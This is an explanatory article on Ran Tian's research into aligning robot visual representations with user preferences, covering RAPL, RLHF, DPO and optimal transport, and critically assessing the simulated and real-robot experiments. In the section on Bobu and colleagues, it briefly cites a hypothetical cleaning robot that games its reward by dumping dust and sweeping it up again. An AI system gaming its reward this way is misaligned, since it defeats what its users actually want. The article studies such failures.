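# Ran Tian on aligning robot visual representations with human preferences

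## Who is Ran Tian, and why does he want robots to learn what people care about first?

Ran Tian, who also publishes as Thomas Tian, is a robotics researcher at NVIDIA Research. He works on alignment for robots, which means getting them to behave the way their users want. His main proposal is that a robot should first learn which features of a scene its user cares about, and only then how to score its own behaviour.

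His standard example is a bag of chips. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm that learned to pick up the bag by copying many different human operators. The user wants the chips whole and would hold the bag by its edges, but the arm often squeezes the middle, which may crush the chips. Because the arm still picks up the bag, it would pass a test that checks only for task success.

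A policy is the rule a robot uses to choose its actions, and a visuomotor policy chooses them from camera images. The arm got its policy through behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, which involves recording what people did in each situation and adjusting the policy until it gives those actions a high probability. A reward function is a rule that scores how good a situation or behaviour is. In reinforcement learning, a robot with a reward function tries things out and keeps what scores well.

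It is hard to write a reward function for "handle my groceries the way I would", so researchers try to learn one. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a person's demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person ranks videos of several robot attempts from better to worse, a neural network learns a score that reproduces the ranking, and the robot's policy is then trained to maximize that score.

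The robot has to start from pixels. A network called a vision encoder turns an image into a much shorter list of numbers, the visual representation, and the robot computes its reward from those numbers. In Tian's simulations there are 32 of them. Most of his argument is about what information ends up in that list.

### From roundabouts to large robot models

Tian worked on traffic before he worked on robot arms. At the University of Michigan, Tian, Li and colleagues (2018) studied game-theoretic driving at roundabouts. In *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) simulated traffic with drivers of different styles so that engineers could test self-driving cars in it. He then took his PhD at UC Berkeley under Masayoshi Tomizuka and Andrea Bajcsy, who is at Carnegie Mellon. His earlier Berkeley papers, on staying safe around unpredictable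 drivers and on robots that influence how people learn, stay close to his game-theoretic work at Michigan.

The large models came in through industry. From 2022 Tian was a long-term intern at Waymo, the self-driving car company, where he worked on driving models from pre-training through preference alignment to shrinking them for use on board. He also contributed to Open X-Embodiment, a very large shared collection of robot demonstrations. NVIDIA's *Thomas Tian* page now lists him as a research scientist in its Autonomous Systems and Physical AI Research group, with the PhD behind him. (The older homepage that Tian kept at Berkeley still describes a student looking for a job.)

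In *Towards Safe and Aligned Embodied AI*, a talk from his last year at Berkeley, Tian starts from classical control, where a robot maximises a reward while keeping its chance of staying in a safe set of states above some threshold. He says this works well when the state and the other agents are clearly defined and the engineer can work out how the state will evolve, but these conditions don't hold in the real world. In older systems, an engineer decided what the state included, such as lane properties and a labelled box around each car. Large pre-trained models take in raw sensor data, and nobody explicitly makes that decision, so what the state includes now depends on the encoder.

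### The argument for aligning the representation first

Tian begins his argument with imitation. In his abstract for the Maryland Robotics Center's *Future Leaders in Robotics and AI Seminar* (2025), he called the objectives behind large robot models "only proxies" for what users and stakeholders care about. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper he co-authored at NVIDIA about a driving model, likewise describes the true goal as the internal reward function that motivated the expert's behaviour.

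In the chip case, behaviour cloning treats every recorded grasp as equally correct. If half the operators squeeze the middle of the bag, a perfect imitator does so half the time, because the training objective doesn't mark the other grasps as better. The objective also doesn't encode priorities, such as safety coming before comfort.

The seminar abstract goes further and says that robots relying on these models often become less likely to follow human preferences. His two main papers on representation alignment don't test this claim, since neither compares a small imitation model with a large one. The argument holds without it, as long as better copying fails to close the gap.

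The robot scores a camera image *o* as *r*(φ(*o*)), where φ is the encoder and *r* is the reward function. Two images with the same representation therefore get the same score, whatever *r* is. If the encoder returns the same numbers for a gripper at the edge of the bag and a gripper at its middle, no reward function can express the user's preference between them.

A milder failure matters more for Tian's method. An encoder can preserve the position of the grip but give it much less weight than lighting, background or the pose of the arm. A flexible reward network could in principle still recover the grip position. But Tian's reward simply measures the distance between two representations, so it will mostly reflect those larger differences.

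So where do the encoders come from? Robotics researchers usually take one that has already learned from a large collection of images or video and tune it on some convenient task. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, object that these tasks "bypass the human's input on what matters to them". One such task is reconstruction: hide most of each video frame and train the network to fill in the missing parts. This favours whatever helps to redraw pixels, and a table's texture may count for more there than how the gripper holds the bag. (Tian and his co-authors offer this as a hypothesis about why such encoders did badly in their tests, which is the right level of confidence.)

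Another common training task is temporal cycle-consistency, in which the encoder learns to match frames from different videos of the same job so that its representation tracks progress through the job. Tian and colleagues grant that this works well when the user only wants the goal reached. Their counterexample is a user who wants two objects pushed across a table together. If the robot pushes just one of them across, the scene looks more like the goal image, so the robot still receives a progress-based reward.

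A third option is to tune the encoder by behaviour cloning, which captures something about the task. But this needs the action recorded for every frame, and it is unclear whether a reward built this way would carry over to a robot with a different body.

Ordinary RLHF asks the user to compare behaviors, but an answer like "Video A is better than video B" gives very little information. From such answers, one network must learn both which parts of the image matter and how to turn them into a score. In Tian and colleagues' hardware experiments, collecting 200 rankings for a single task took about a day. At that rate, collecting rankings for a household robot with fifty tasks would take about fifty days.

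Tian's method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), uses the rankings "exclusively" to train the encoder. For the reward, he draws on an old idea from inverse reinforcement learning, that the right reward is the one that makes the robot's behaviour indistinguishable from the person's ideal behaviour. Given features that capture what the person cares about, the robot can score itself by how closely its features match those of a video the person likes. This matching needs no further rankings, but someone has to supply at least one example of good behaviour, which ordinary RLHF doesn't need.

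### Necessary, or just cheaper?

According to the closing slide of the talk, we need robot representations to "understand what 'matters' to us". This could mean that a robot *cannot* be aligned until somebody aligns its representation in a separate first step, or that the separate step saves human effort. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other.

When he is being careful, Tian claims only that representation alignment "reduces the reliance on human preference feedback", as he says on an earlier slide in the same talk. He and his colleagues are more explicit in the 2023 paper. When they doubled the number of rankings for RLHF from 150 to 300, the resulting policy improved, and they took this as a sign that the one-step method could produce an aligned policy with enough feedback. Tian therefore can't be read as saying that a robot's representation must be aligned first.

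Any reward that tracks the user's wishes about the chips must still respond, somewhere inside the network, to how the gripper holds the bag. That is nearly a truism, and RLHF that works has learned such features too. Tian's contribution is to learn them in a separate stage, and the case for doing so depends on how hard human feedback is to collect.

Human feedback is harder to collect for robots than for chatbots. A person can judge a chatbot's answer as soon as it is written, but can tell little from a robot's chosen actions until a real robot has carried them out, and then someone has to reset the table. Much of this work would go away if a machine could do the judging. In 2024, however, Tian and colleagues thought that the AI-generated feedback used for language models would not transfer directly, because robot models differ too much in the inputs they take.

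General-purpose reward models for robots have since appeared, and Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three of them with human evaluators. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the models ranked pairs of robot videos the same way people did 72 to 77 percent of the time. On tool use, they agreed with people 52 to 62 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. One of the three ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, so the exact numbers will soon be out of date. But they suggest that human rankings were still needed for the harder tasks.

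In 2023 Tian argued that rewards miss the user's preferences when encoders have never learned what users care about. In 2026 he and his co-authors blamed missing data. They say robot datasets, including Open X-Embodiment, which he helped to build, consist almost entirely of successes, so reward models have had few examples of bad behaviour to learn from.

They do consider the objection that the real problem is poor representations, because the models lack touch, force and sound. They reply that people judge the same behaviour accurately without those signals. This counts against the complaint about missing sensors, but not against Tian's older complaint, because a person watching a video already has an excellent visual representation. People's accuracy shows that the information is in the pixels, but leaves open whether a given encoder keeps it.

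In the same paper, Tian and colleagues also gave the GPT-5-based model videos of real robot failures as examples in its prompt. Without any retraining, its accuracy on the simple tasks rose by about 8 percent. On the hardest tasks, the videos alone did not help, but adding moment-by-moment scores for the failures raised accuracy by about 10 percent. Because the encoder had not changed, its representation must already have contained at least some of what people cared about, and the model had not been using it. So for large pre-trained models, aligning the encoder is one of several remedies.

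### What Bobu and colleagues had already argued

Others proposed before Tian that robots and people should share a representation. A 2022 workshop paper, *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, called for explicit work on this shared representation alongside learning the task. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) gave the full version of the argument in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, which reviewed more than 100 robotics papers from this angle. Their co-author Anca Dragan also worked with Tian on his earlier papers about human drivers and human learning.

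They start with the example of a robot carrying a coffee mug. Its user may care about the angle of the mug and its distance from their belongings. A robot whose representation leaves these out will learn the wrong reward even from good human input, because the person gives feedback based on their own representation and the robot interprets it as if it were based on the robot's. In the extreme case, a cleaning robot whose representation holds only the amount of dust collected can maximise its reward by dumping the dust out and sweeping it up again.

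Bobu and colleagues set four requirements. The representation should capture everything relevant to the task, leave out what is irrelevant, take little human effort to learn, and be something people can interpret. They turn the first three into a formula. Write φ_R for the robot's representation and φ_H for the human's. Alignment is high when a simple linear map *F* takes φ_R close to φ_H across all situations, with a penalty for every extra dimension in φ_R:

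alignment = − min over *F* of Σ ‖*F*ᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

Here λ sets how much size counts. Their review concludes that more structure in the representation improves both alignment and performance, but always requires more human effort.

Tian's papers address the problem in raw video, where that effort looked worst. Earlier methods let people select features, build new ones or judge which behaviours were similar, but Tian and colleagues point out that these methods worked with either predefined features or low-dimensional states such as object positions. One earlier method handled images but needed a reward signal for each one, so it can't be used when the reward is what has to be learned. Tian starts from a pre-trained vision encoder and asks the user only to rank videos. He and his co-authors say they were the first to align pre-trained visual models with user preferences this way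 for robot learning.

He also changes the definition of alignment. Bobu's formula lets the linear map stretch or shrink any feature, so a representation can score well even if the grip on the chip bag barely affects the distance between two videos. Tian defines alignment by whether the robot and the person agree on which videos are alike. He needs this stricter definition because his reward is itself a distance.

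This approach sacrifices interpretability, the fourth of Bobu's requirements. An engineer can read a list of hand-defined features, such as "distance from cup to laptop", and see at once if something is missing. An engineer can't do that with thirty-two unlabelled numbers, and the nearest substitute in Tian's papers is a heat map of which parts of the image contribute most to them.

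## How does his method learn from ranked videos, and what did the simulations show?

Users give RAPL feedback only by ranking sets of three videos of the robot. Tian takes each ranking to mean that the best video is more like the second-best than the worst. Training then adjusts the encoder until its distances between the videos agree with that judgement. Tian and colleagues presented the method in *What Matters to You?* at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, with tests only in simulation. The longer version, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, adds baselines to those tests.

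### From a ranking to a distance

Take three videos A, B and C, and some distance *d* between two videos once an encoder φ has turned their frames into numbers. Tian and colleagues describe the encoder by all the comparisons that come out true under it:

S_φ = { (A, B, C) : d(φ(A), φ(B)) < d(φ(A), φ(C)) }

This set, which they call the representation space, holds every triplet in which A is closer to B than to C. The alignment problem is to find the robot encoder φ_R whose set differs least from the set belonging to the human's own representation φ_H:

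min over φ_R of ℓ(S_φR, S_φH)

Here ℓ is a penalty for disagreement. Nobody can solve this exactly, because φ_H can't be observed directly and there are infinitely many triplets. So Tian and colleagues use a sample of triplets ranked by the user. If the user ranks A above B above C, they make A the anchor and assume that B is closer to A than C is.

That assumption can fail. Suppose the user wants two objects pushed together and kept out of a forbidden zone. Video A leaves the objects slightly apart, B keeps them together but strays into the zone, and C leaves them very far apart. The user could rank them A, B, C and still say that A looks more like C, since both leave the objects apart. Tian and colleagues get around this by asking for a "preference-based notion of similarity", so the encoder learns how much two videos differ in merit.

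A ranking therefore reveals only the features that affect the user's preference. If a user doesn't care about colour, their rankings give no information about it, and nothing in training encourages the representation to keep it. This is useful when the table is full of distracting objects. But it means that RAPL doesn't recover all of φ_H, even though the paper's notation sets φ_R equal to an estimate of it. If colour later starts to matter to the user, they have to rank more videos.

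To train on the rankings, Tian uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for the probability that a person picks one option over another:

P(B is closer to A than C is) = e^(−d(A,B)) / ( e^(−d(A,B)) + e^(−d(A,C)) )

When B and C are equally far from A, the probability is one half, and it rises towards 1 as B moves closer to A and C moves away. Training changes the encoder to make the user's actual rankings as probable as possible. Ordinary RLHF uses the same formula, with each video's total reward in place of RAPL's negative distance.

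### Comparing two videos

Two good videos may run at different speeds, so comparing the tenth frame of one with the tenth frame of the other would penalise a robot just for being slow. Tian uses optimal transport instead. Picture each frame of video A as a small pile of sand, with all the piles the same size, and each frame of B as a hole that takes exactly one pile. A pile can be split between holes. The cost *c* of moving sand from one frame to another is the difference between their representations, and the distance between the videos is the cost of the cheapest complete plan:

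d(A, B) = min over μ of Σ_t Σ_s μ(t,s) · c(φ(A_t), φ(B_s))

where μ(t,s) is the amount of sand that goes from frame *t* of A to frame *s* of B. Finding the exact minimum is slow, so Tian and colleagues use Sinkhorn's algorithm, which gives a small bonus to plans that spread the sand out and quickly finds an approximate answer. (Their 2024 version prints this distance with a minus sign in front. That has to be a slip, because it would make the more distant video the more probable match.)

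A small invented example shows what training does. Each frame records two numbers, the arm's position and the gap between two objects that the user wants pushed together. Each video has two frames, which are weighted equally.

- The anchor video is (0, 0), (1, 0).
- The better of the other two is (0.6, 0), (1.6, 0). The arm is further along, but the objects stay together.
- The worse one is (0, 1), (1, 1). The arm moves exactly as in the anchor, but the objects are apart.

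The mismatch between two frames is a weighted sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the encoder initially gives the arm a weight of 1 and the gap a weight of 0.1. The plan with the smallest total mismatch pairs the first frames with each other and the second frames with each other. For the better video, each pair has a mismatch of 0.6, so the distance is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. For the worse video, the distance is only 0.1.

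| Weight on arm | Weight on gap | Distance to better video | Distance to worse video | Probability of the user's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.72 |

With the initial weights, the model gives the user's ranking a probability below one half. Swapping the weights raises that probability to 0.72, so training moves the encoder toward the swapped weights.

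The numbers in the real encoder aren't labelled "arm" or "gap". Tian and colleagues start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and train only its last layer, a linear map with 32 outputs. RAPL can therefore scale and combine the features the network already computes, but it can't create new ones.

### From a distance to a reward

Once training is over, the encoder stays fixed. The robot tries something, and its reward for each frame *o_t* is minus that frame's share of the cost of matching the attempt to an expert video *e*:

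r(o_t) = − Σ_s μ*(t,s) · c(φ(o_t), φ(e_s))

where μ* is the cheapest plan. If the anchor in the example serves as the expert video, the initial weights give the better video a total reward of −0.6 and the worse one −0.1, so the robot would learn to leave the objects apart. With the weights swapped the totals are −0.06 and −1.0, and the robot would learn to keep them together.

Optimal transport ignores the order of the frames, so the anchor video played backwards has a distance of zero from the original. This probably matters little when a robot pushes two objects across a table, since the attempt has to begin where the objects are. It matters more in long tasks with many steps. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, say that matching by optimal transport often loses the order of events in such tasks, and that robots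 trained on it tend to abandon the goal. They use a score that credits a step only if the robot has already been through the earlier ones.

### How Tian tested it

The user in these experiments was a program that ranked videos with a known reward function. Tian and colleagues used the same function to decide whether the robot had succeeded. This let them compare each learned reward with the true one and easily vary the number of rankings, but the program, unlike a person, never got tired or contradicted an earlier answer. The researchers chose the pool of videos so that good, middling and bad behaviour were about equally common, which they could do only because they already knew the reward. They say future work should study this choice further.

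They began with X-Magical, a flat toy world in which a simple robot pushes objects into a goal area. In the avoiding task, the user wanted the objects kept out of an off-limits zone on the way. In the grouping task, the user wanted two objects pushed together, and the true reward was

r = −(distance of the farther object from the goal) − (gap between the objects)

They then repeated the grouping task in a more realistic physics simulator with a Franka, a robot arm common in research labs. A harder version, called clutter, added objects in distracting colours. In this version, the user wanted the rectangular blocks pushed together and the cubes left alone, and the arm had to grasp one block and use it to push the other.

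RAPL and RLHF each learned from the same 150 ranked triplets. Tian and colleagues gave the policies the true positions of the arm and the objects and used camera images only for the reward, so that a difference in success would come from the reward and not from how well a policy processed images. This is a sensible control, but it means that these experiments did not train a visuomotor policy.

### Results

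In X-Magical, robots trained with RAPL succeeded about 80 percent of the time on the avoiding task and about 60 percent on the grouping task, roughly as often as robots trained on the true reward. RLHF, which Tian and colleagues call "a competitive baseline" in X-Magical, did nearly as well, and its reward curves looked much like RAPL's.

The gap between RAPL and the baselines was larger with the Franka arm. RAPL reached about 70 percent success on grouping and about 65 percent on clutter, again close to the results with the true reward, while no baseline got much above 10 percent with the same amount of training. Most of these baselines used the same transport reward as RAPL but a different encoder.

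Tian and colleagues also checked the rewards directly by computing Spearman's correlation between the learned reward and the true one over each of 100 videos. A value of 1 means that the two always rise and fall together, and 0 means no relation.

| Source of the reward | Franka, grouping | Franka, clutter | Kuka, grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| RLHF | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
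| Transport, encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of video | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| The same encoder, tuned further on images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Transport, ImageNet encoder | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Transport, R3M encoder (trained on first-person video and language) | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

RAPL's correlations are moderate, but its policies did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, so the correlation is at best a rough guide to how well a policy will perform.

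The Kuka column shows how well the reward transferred to a different robot arm. The simulated user ranked only videos of the Franka arm, and the reward was then used to train the Kuka by comparing it with expert videos of the Franka. RAPL again came close to the true reward, while the baselines barely succeeded. In X-Magical, an encoder trained on videos of a short stick-shaped robot was used to train a longer one, and success at grouping rose from about 60 to about 80 percent. A longer stick is better at holding two objects together, so the increase is expected if the reward tracks the objects rather than the robot's shape.

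RAPL also worked with fewer triplet rankings, though its success rate fell. On Franka grouping, it succeeded about 70 percent of the time with 150 rankings, 65 percent with 100, 58 percent with 50 and 45 percent with 25. In an X-Magical task where the user cared only about reaching the goal, RAPL with 150 rankings did about as well as an encoder trained for temporal cycle-consistency on 500 demonstrations.

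### Was it a fair race with RLHF?

The transport baselines failed even though they used the same kind of reward and the same expert videos as RAPL, which is good evidence that the encoder matters.

The comparison with RLHF is harder to interpret because RAPL's reward used expert demonstrations, while the RLHF baseline had none. For each attempt, RAPL used the closest of 10 demonstrations. These may have required little extra human work, since the paper's appendix describes them as preferred videos from the ranking data, but they still gave RAPL information that RLHF did not have.

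This information may have helped in the X-Magical experiments. In the avoiding task, the robot reached 70 percent success after 10 rounds of training with RAPL's reward, compared with 100 rounds with the true reward. No reward can be better aligned with the user than the true one, so alignment can't explain the faster training. The most likely explanation is the expert videos, which show the robot a path to the goal as well as the goal itself.

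RAPL had both rankings and expert videos, while every baseline had at most one. The comparison lacks a baseline that uses the RLHF encoder to compute the transport reward with the same 10 videos. Tian and colleagues already had that encoder, because they drew heat maps of what it responded to. If this combination had done well, much of RAPL's success would be due to the expert videos, whereas if it had failed, we would know that training on triplets gives a better encoder than training on rewards.

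RLHF's failure on the Franka arm surprised Tian and his colleagues, so they looked into the cause. After 350 rounds of training, the policy scored highly on the reward that RLHF had learned, but its true success rate was still near zero. The problem was therefore the reward, not a failure to maximise it. The heat maps supported this conclusion, since the RLHF encoder responded strongly to the robot arm and the background, while RAPL's responded strongly to the objects and the goal area.

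When RLHF was given 300 triplets, its encoder shifted somewhat towards the objects. Tian and colleagues report that RAPL, with half the data, still beat the improved policy by 75 percent. They can't mean percentage points, because RAPL itself only reached about 70 percent. If they mean a relative difference, RLHF reached about 40 percent if the base is RLHF's score, or about 18 percent if it is RAPL's. They describe RLHF's improvement as slight, which fits the lower number better. They tried RLHF with only two dataset sizes, so we don't know how many rankings it would need to catch up.

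### What others found

The closest experiment to the missing baseline comes from another lab, and triplets performed poorly in it. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) followed Tian in training an encoder on ranked triplets in X-Magical, but dropped optimal transport. Their reward was the straight-line distance between the encoder's representations of the current image and an average goal image. They trained on videos of three robot bodies, including many poor attempts, and tested on a fourth.

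RLHF clearly outperformed the triplet method. On videos of the new body, its reward ordered 85 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 67 percent for the triplet method, and its policies were also much better. RLHF used far less training data: 5,000 pairwise labels, compared with 4,000 training steps of 32 triplets each for the triplet method.

Mattson and colleagues called the result surprising and suggested that the mixed-quality videos or the missing optimal transport could explain it. Their task was also simpler. The robot only had to push three blocks into a zone, so there was no preference beyond progress to learn from the triplets. They also used 5,000 labels, over thirty times what Tian gave RLHF, which fits the view that RLHF works once it has enough feedback. So I wouldn't count this as a failed replication of RAPL, but it does suggest that triplet training is not enough by itself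 and that a good part of RAPL's success comes from matching against whole expert videos.

More recent work suggests that the encoder may not need the rankings at all. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an off-the-shelf video model unchanged. Starting with 10 labelled pairs of clips, they used optimal transport to match unlabelled clips to similar labelled ones and copied the preferences to thousands of new pairs. They then trained an ordinary reward model on all the pairs. With so few labels, this beat existing methods for learning from preferences on a fixed dataset.

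The off-the-shelf encoders Tian tested did badly under optimal transport, but they processed one image at a time, while a video model represents a whole clip, including how things move. His result may therefore apply less broadly to general-purpose features than it seemed to in 2023. But the simulated part of the newer study used standard benchmarks for walking and handling objects, with labels computed from each benchmark's own reward. Those simulations didn't test preferences like "push them together", where Tian expects general-purpose features to fall short.

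Tian and his co-authors acknowledged that the first paper had not shown that RAPL works with real people's preferences or on real hardware. They also wanted to find a better way to choose which videos to show the user, to combine rankings with spoken or written feedback, and to keep tuning the encoder while the robot learns.

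## Does the method work on real robots with little human feedback?

The method probably works on real robots with little human feedback, but the evidence is one small experiment. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian and colleagues tested RAPL on a real Franka arm in three household tasks. With 20 rankings per task, the arm did what the user wanted in about 30 of 45 trials, up from 12. The paper dates from December 2024 and still seems to be a preprint.

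In simulation, the robot learned by trial and error, using RAPL's reward. Trial and error is hard to do on a real arm, and good simulators rarely exist for soft objects like a bag of chips. So Tian and colleagues used the reward to produce extra rankings and trained the policy directly on them.

### Diffusion policies and direct preference optimisation

The arm ran a diffusion policy, a visuomotor policy that works much like an image generator. It starts with a random sequence of movements and removes the randomness in small steps, guided by the camera images, until a usable motion remains. Different random starts can lead to different motions, so the policy can learn several ways of doing a task without averaging them. This matters for the chip bag, because averaging a grasp at the left edge with one at the right edge would make the robot squeeze the middle.

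Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a variant of RLHF that needs no reinforcement learning. It takes two motions that start from the same image *o*, a preferred one *a*⁺ and a rejected one *a*⁻, and compares how likely each is under the new policy π and the old policy π_ref:

ratio(a) = π(a | o) / π_ref(a | o)

P(a⁺ beats a⁻) = ratio(a⁺)^α / ( ratio(a⁺)^α + ratio(a⁻)^α )

Training changes π to maximize this probability across all the ranked pairs, and α controls how far π moves from the old policy. At the start both ratios are 1, so the probability is 0.5. If α is 1 and the new policy makes the preferred motion twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the probability rises to 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

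DPO needs no simulator, but it does need a lot of rankings, which is why Tian and colleagues brought in RAPL.

### From 20 rankings to 200

For each task, the researchers recorded 100 demonstrations that covered several ways of doing it and trained a diffusion policy on them. They ran this policy from varied starting arrangements and filmed the results. They then trained RAPL's encoder on 20 rankings of these videos from the user. Finally, they used RAPL's reward to generate 200 synthetic rankings and retrained the policy on those with DPO.

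Only the reward used the aligned encoder. The policy kept its own vision encoder, which had learned from the demonstrations.

The user wanted the arm to:

- pick up a cup by its handle, without touching the inside and contaminating the water
- pick up a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl, without holding the tines or dropping it
- pick up a bag of chips by its edges

Tian and colleagues tested each policy in 15 random arrangements per task. Each time, the policy generated 100 possible motions, software sorted them into four groups, and the arm carried out the most likely one. The user then graded the behaviour as good or bad. The scores below are the share of behaviours graded good.

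| Source of the rankings used for DPO | Human rankings per task | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before alignment) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Labelled by hand | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RLHF | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| RLHF, more data | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Transport, cycle-consistency encoder | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Transport, encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
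| Transport, R3M encoder | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Each score comes from 15 trials, so a gap of 0.1 is only one or two trials. On the cup, RAPL's 0.8 means 12 good trials, and the 0.7 from hand-labelled rankings means 10 or 11. That difference is too small to conclude that RAPL did better.

Combining the three tasks reduces the noise in the results. RAPL got 29 to 31 good trials out of 45, as did the hand-labelled rankings. RLHF with the same 20 rankings got 11 to 13, no better than the 12 before alignment. These are ranges because the paper rounds its scores. RAPL's lead over both RLHF and the pre-alignment result is very unlikely to be luck.

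RLHF with 60 rankings succeeded in 22 or 23 trials. RAPL's lead here is only six to nine trials, which could be due to chance, and more than half of it comes from the chip bag.

The chip bag also produced the result that least supports Tian's argument. The cycle-consistency encoder, which learns to track progress without using rankings, got 9 good trials, against 10 or 11 for RAPL. So on Tian's standard example, the experiment is only weak evidence that the encoder had to learn from the user's rankings. The cup and fork results support his argument better. The same encoder got 6 good trials on the cup against RAPL's 12, and 1 or 2 on the fork against 7 or 8.

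The task given to DPO was also fairly easy. The arm already picked up the chips acceptably in 6 of 15 trials, so DPO only had to make that behaviour more common. Tian and colleagues didn't try the simpler approach of throwing out the demonstrations the user dislikes and copying the rest.

### What "5x less" compares

The paper's headline claim is that RAPL needs "5x less" human preference data, based on comparing RAPL's 20 rankings with the 100 that the researchers labelled by hand for DPO. The researchers chose both numbers in advance. They didn't test whether DPO would have worked as well with 50 or 20 hand-labelled rankings, so we don't know how many fewer rankings RAPL needs.

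The two kinds of ranking may not be equal either. Each of RAPL's ranked triplets contains three pairwise comparisons, while DPO learns from pairs. If the 100 hand-labelled rankings were pairs, RAPL reduced the user's comparisons from 100 to at most 60, which is a much smaller saving. But watching three videos takes less time than watching three separate pairs.

According to the paper's conclusion, RAPL needed five times less data "than prior methods", but the larger dataset used for RLHF, the main prior method, was only three times the size of RAPL's.

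On the closing slide of his talk, Tian raises the figure to "10x less human budget". This probably comes from an earlier slide, which shows 20 human rankings turning into 200 synthetic ones. But the published results include no policy trained on 200 human rankings, so they don't show a tenfold reduction in human feedback.

The paper refers throughout to "the end-user", who both ranked the videos and graded the final behaviour. It doesn't say how many people filled this role, whether they were members of the team, or whether the grader knew which policy was running. A grader who knew could have favoured RAPL in borderline cases.

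The three preferences are also nearly universal. Few people want crushed chips or a fork held by the tines. The experiment therefore shows that RAPL can learn a sensible standard from real videos, but not that it can tell one user's taste from another's.

### A traffic model that learned without human rankings

Tian's other large test of preference alignment, done at Waymo with Kratarth Goel, used no human rankings. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (Tian and Goel, 2025) starts with a small model that simulates traffic. Given one second of a recorded scene, the model generates the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. It selects their movements ten times a second, much as a language model selects the next word.

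Ranking such scenes is slow. Tian and Goel had five people rank 500 pairs of simulations by how realistic they looked. A pair with one road user took 0.7 seconds on average, and a pair with 80 took 42 seconds. At these rates, one person would have needed about 633 days to rank all the pairs the researchers used for training.

The preferences came from recorded human driving. For each recorded scene, the model generated 64 continuations, and optimal transport was used to measure how far each was from what the people had done. The 16 closest counted as preferred and the 16 farthest as rejected. The model was then trained on pairs of preferred and rejected continuations, using a method closely related to DPO.

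The distance used five features that engineers had picked: collisions, distance to the road's edge, clearance to other road users, control effort and speed. Tian and Goel also set the weights by hand, such as 10 for collisions and 1 for speed. So this method keeps RAPL's matching but leaves out its central step, learning from people which features matter.

They explain in an appendix that they chose these features because the driving industry has tested them thoroughly, while a learned encoder might pick up misleading patterns. They mention RAPL as a possible remedy but note that it had been "only validated in simple simulation settings".

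| Model | Parameters | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and Goel's model before alignment | 1 million | 0.721 |
| The same model after alignment | 1 million | 0.739 |
| BehaviorGPT | 3 million | 0.747 |
| Trajeglish | 35 million | 0.721 |
| SMART | 102 million | 0.761 |

In the abstract, Tian and Goel call the aligned model "comparable to state-of-the-art large imitation-based models". That is generous, because alignment closed a little under half of the gap to SMART, and the model still scored below BehaviorGPT, which is only three times its size. They acknowledge the shortfall and attribute it mainly to the small model they started with.

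The aligned model scored higher than Trajeglish, but the small model had already tied with Trajeglish before alignment. The Trajeglish figures also appear to contain a mistake, because its three component scores are identical to the aligned model's but its overall score is lower.

The realism score uses the same features as the preference distance. Tian and Goel are right that the two measures differ, but a model trained to match human driving on these features has an advantage on a test that also uses them.

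Changing the features gave the most useful result for Tian's larger argument. Realism fell to 0.710 when the distance used only progress and to 0.705 when it used only comfort, both worse than with no alignment. This supports his view that matching good behaviour works only if the features are right, although engineers supplied the features here.

Tian and Goel also tried training the model only to copy the 32 continuations closest to the real driving, but realism barely rose, from 0.721 to 0.723. In traffic, the model needed bad examples as well as good ones. This is some reason to doubt that throwing out bad demonstrations would have been enough for the robot arm.

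Preference training made the traffic model less realistic when there were few synthetic rankings per scene, and helped only when there were more. This fits the decision to expand 20 human rankings into 200 before retraining the arm.

In his talk, Tian showed another version of the traffic model that used aligned features learned from 5,000 preference rankings. According to the slide, it was "comparable to" a model 100 times larger. This would be a test of RAPL outside robot arms, but the conference paper doesn't include it, so the only evidence is a chart on a slide.

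### What remains of the idea at NVIDIA

*Alpamayo-R1*, the NVIDIA driving model that Tian worked on, adds a stage of reinforcement learning to correct for the limits of imitation, the same problem his own method addresses. Unlike his method, the reward in that stage uses neither human rankings nor an aligned encoder.

The model writes a short explanation of what it is about to do and then plans a path. Its reward has three parts:

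- Another AI model scores the explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation.
- A set of rules checks whether the planned path matches the explanation, and gives 1 if it does and 0 if not.
- A formula scores the path for closeness to the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion.

People still have some influence, because human annotators wrote or checked some of the reference explanations. But these explanations describe good driving in general, and nobody asks individual passengers for their preferences.

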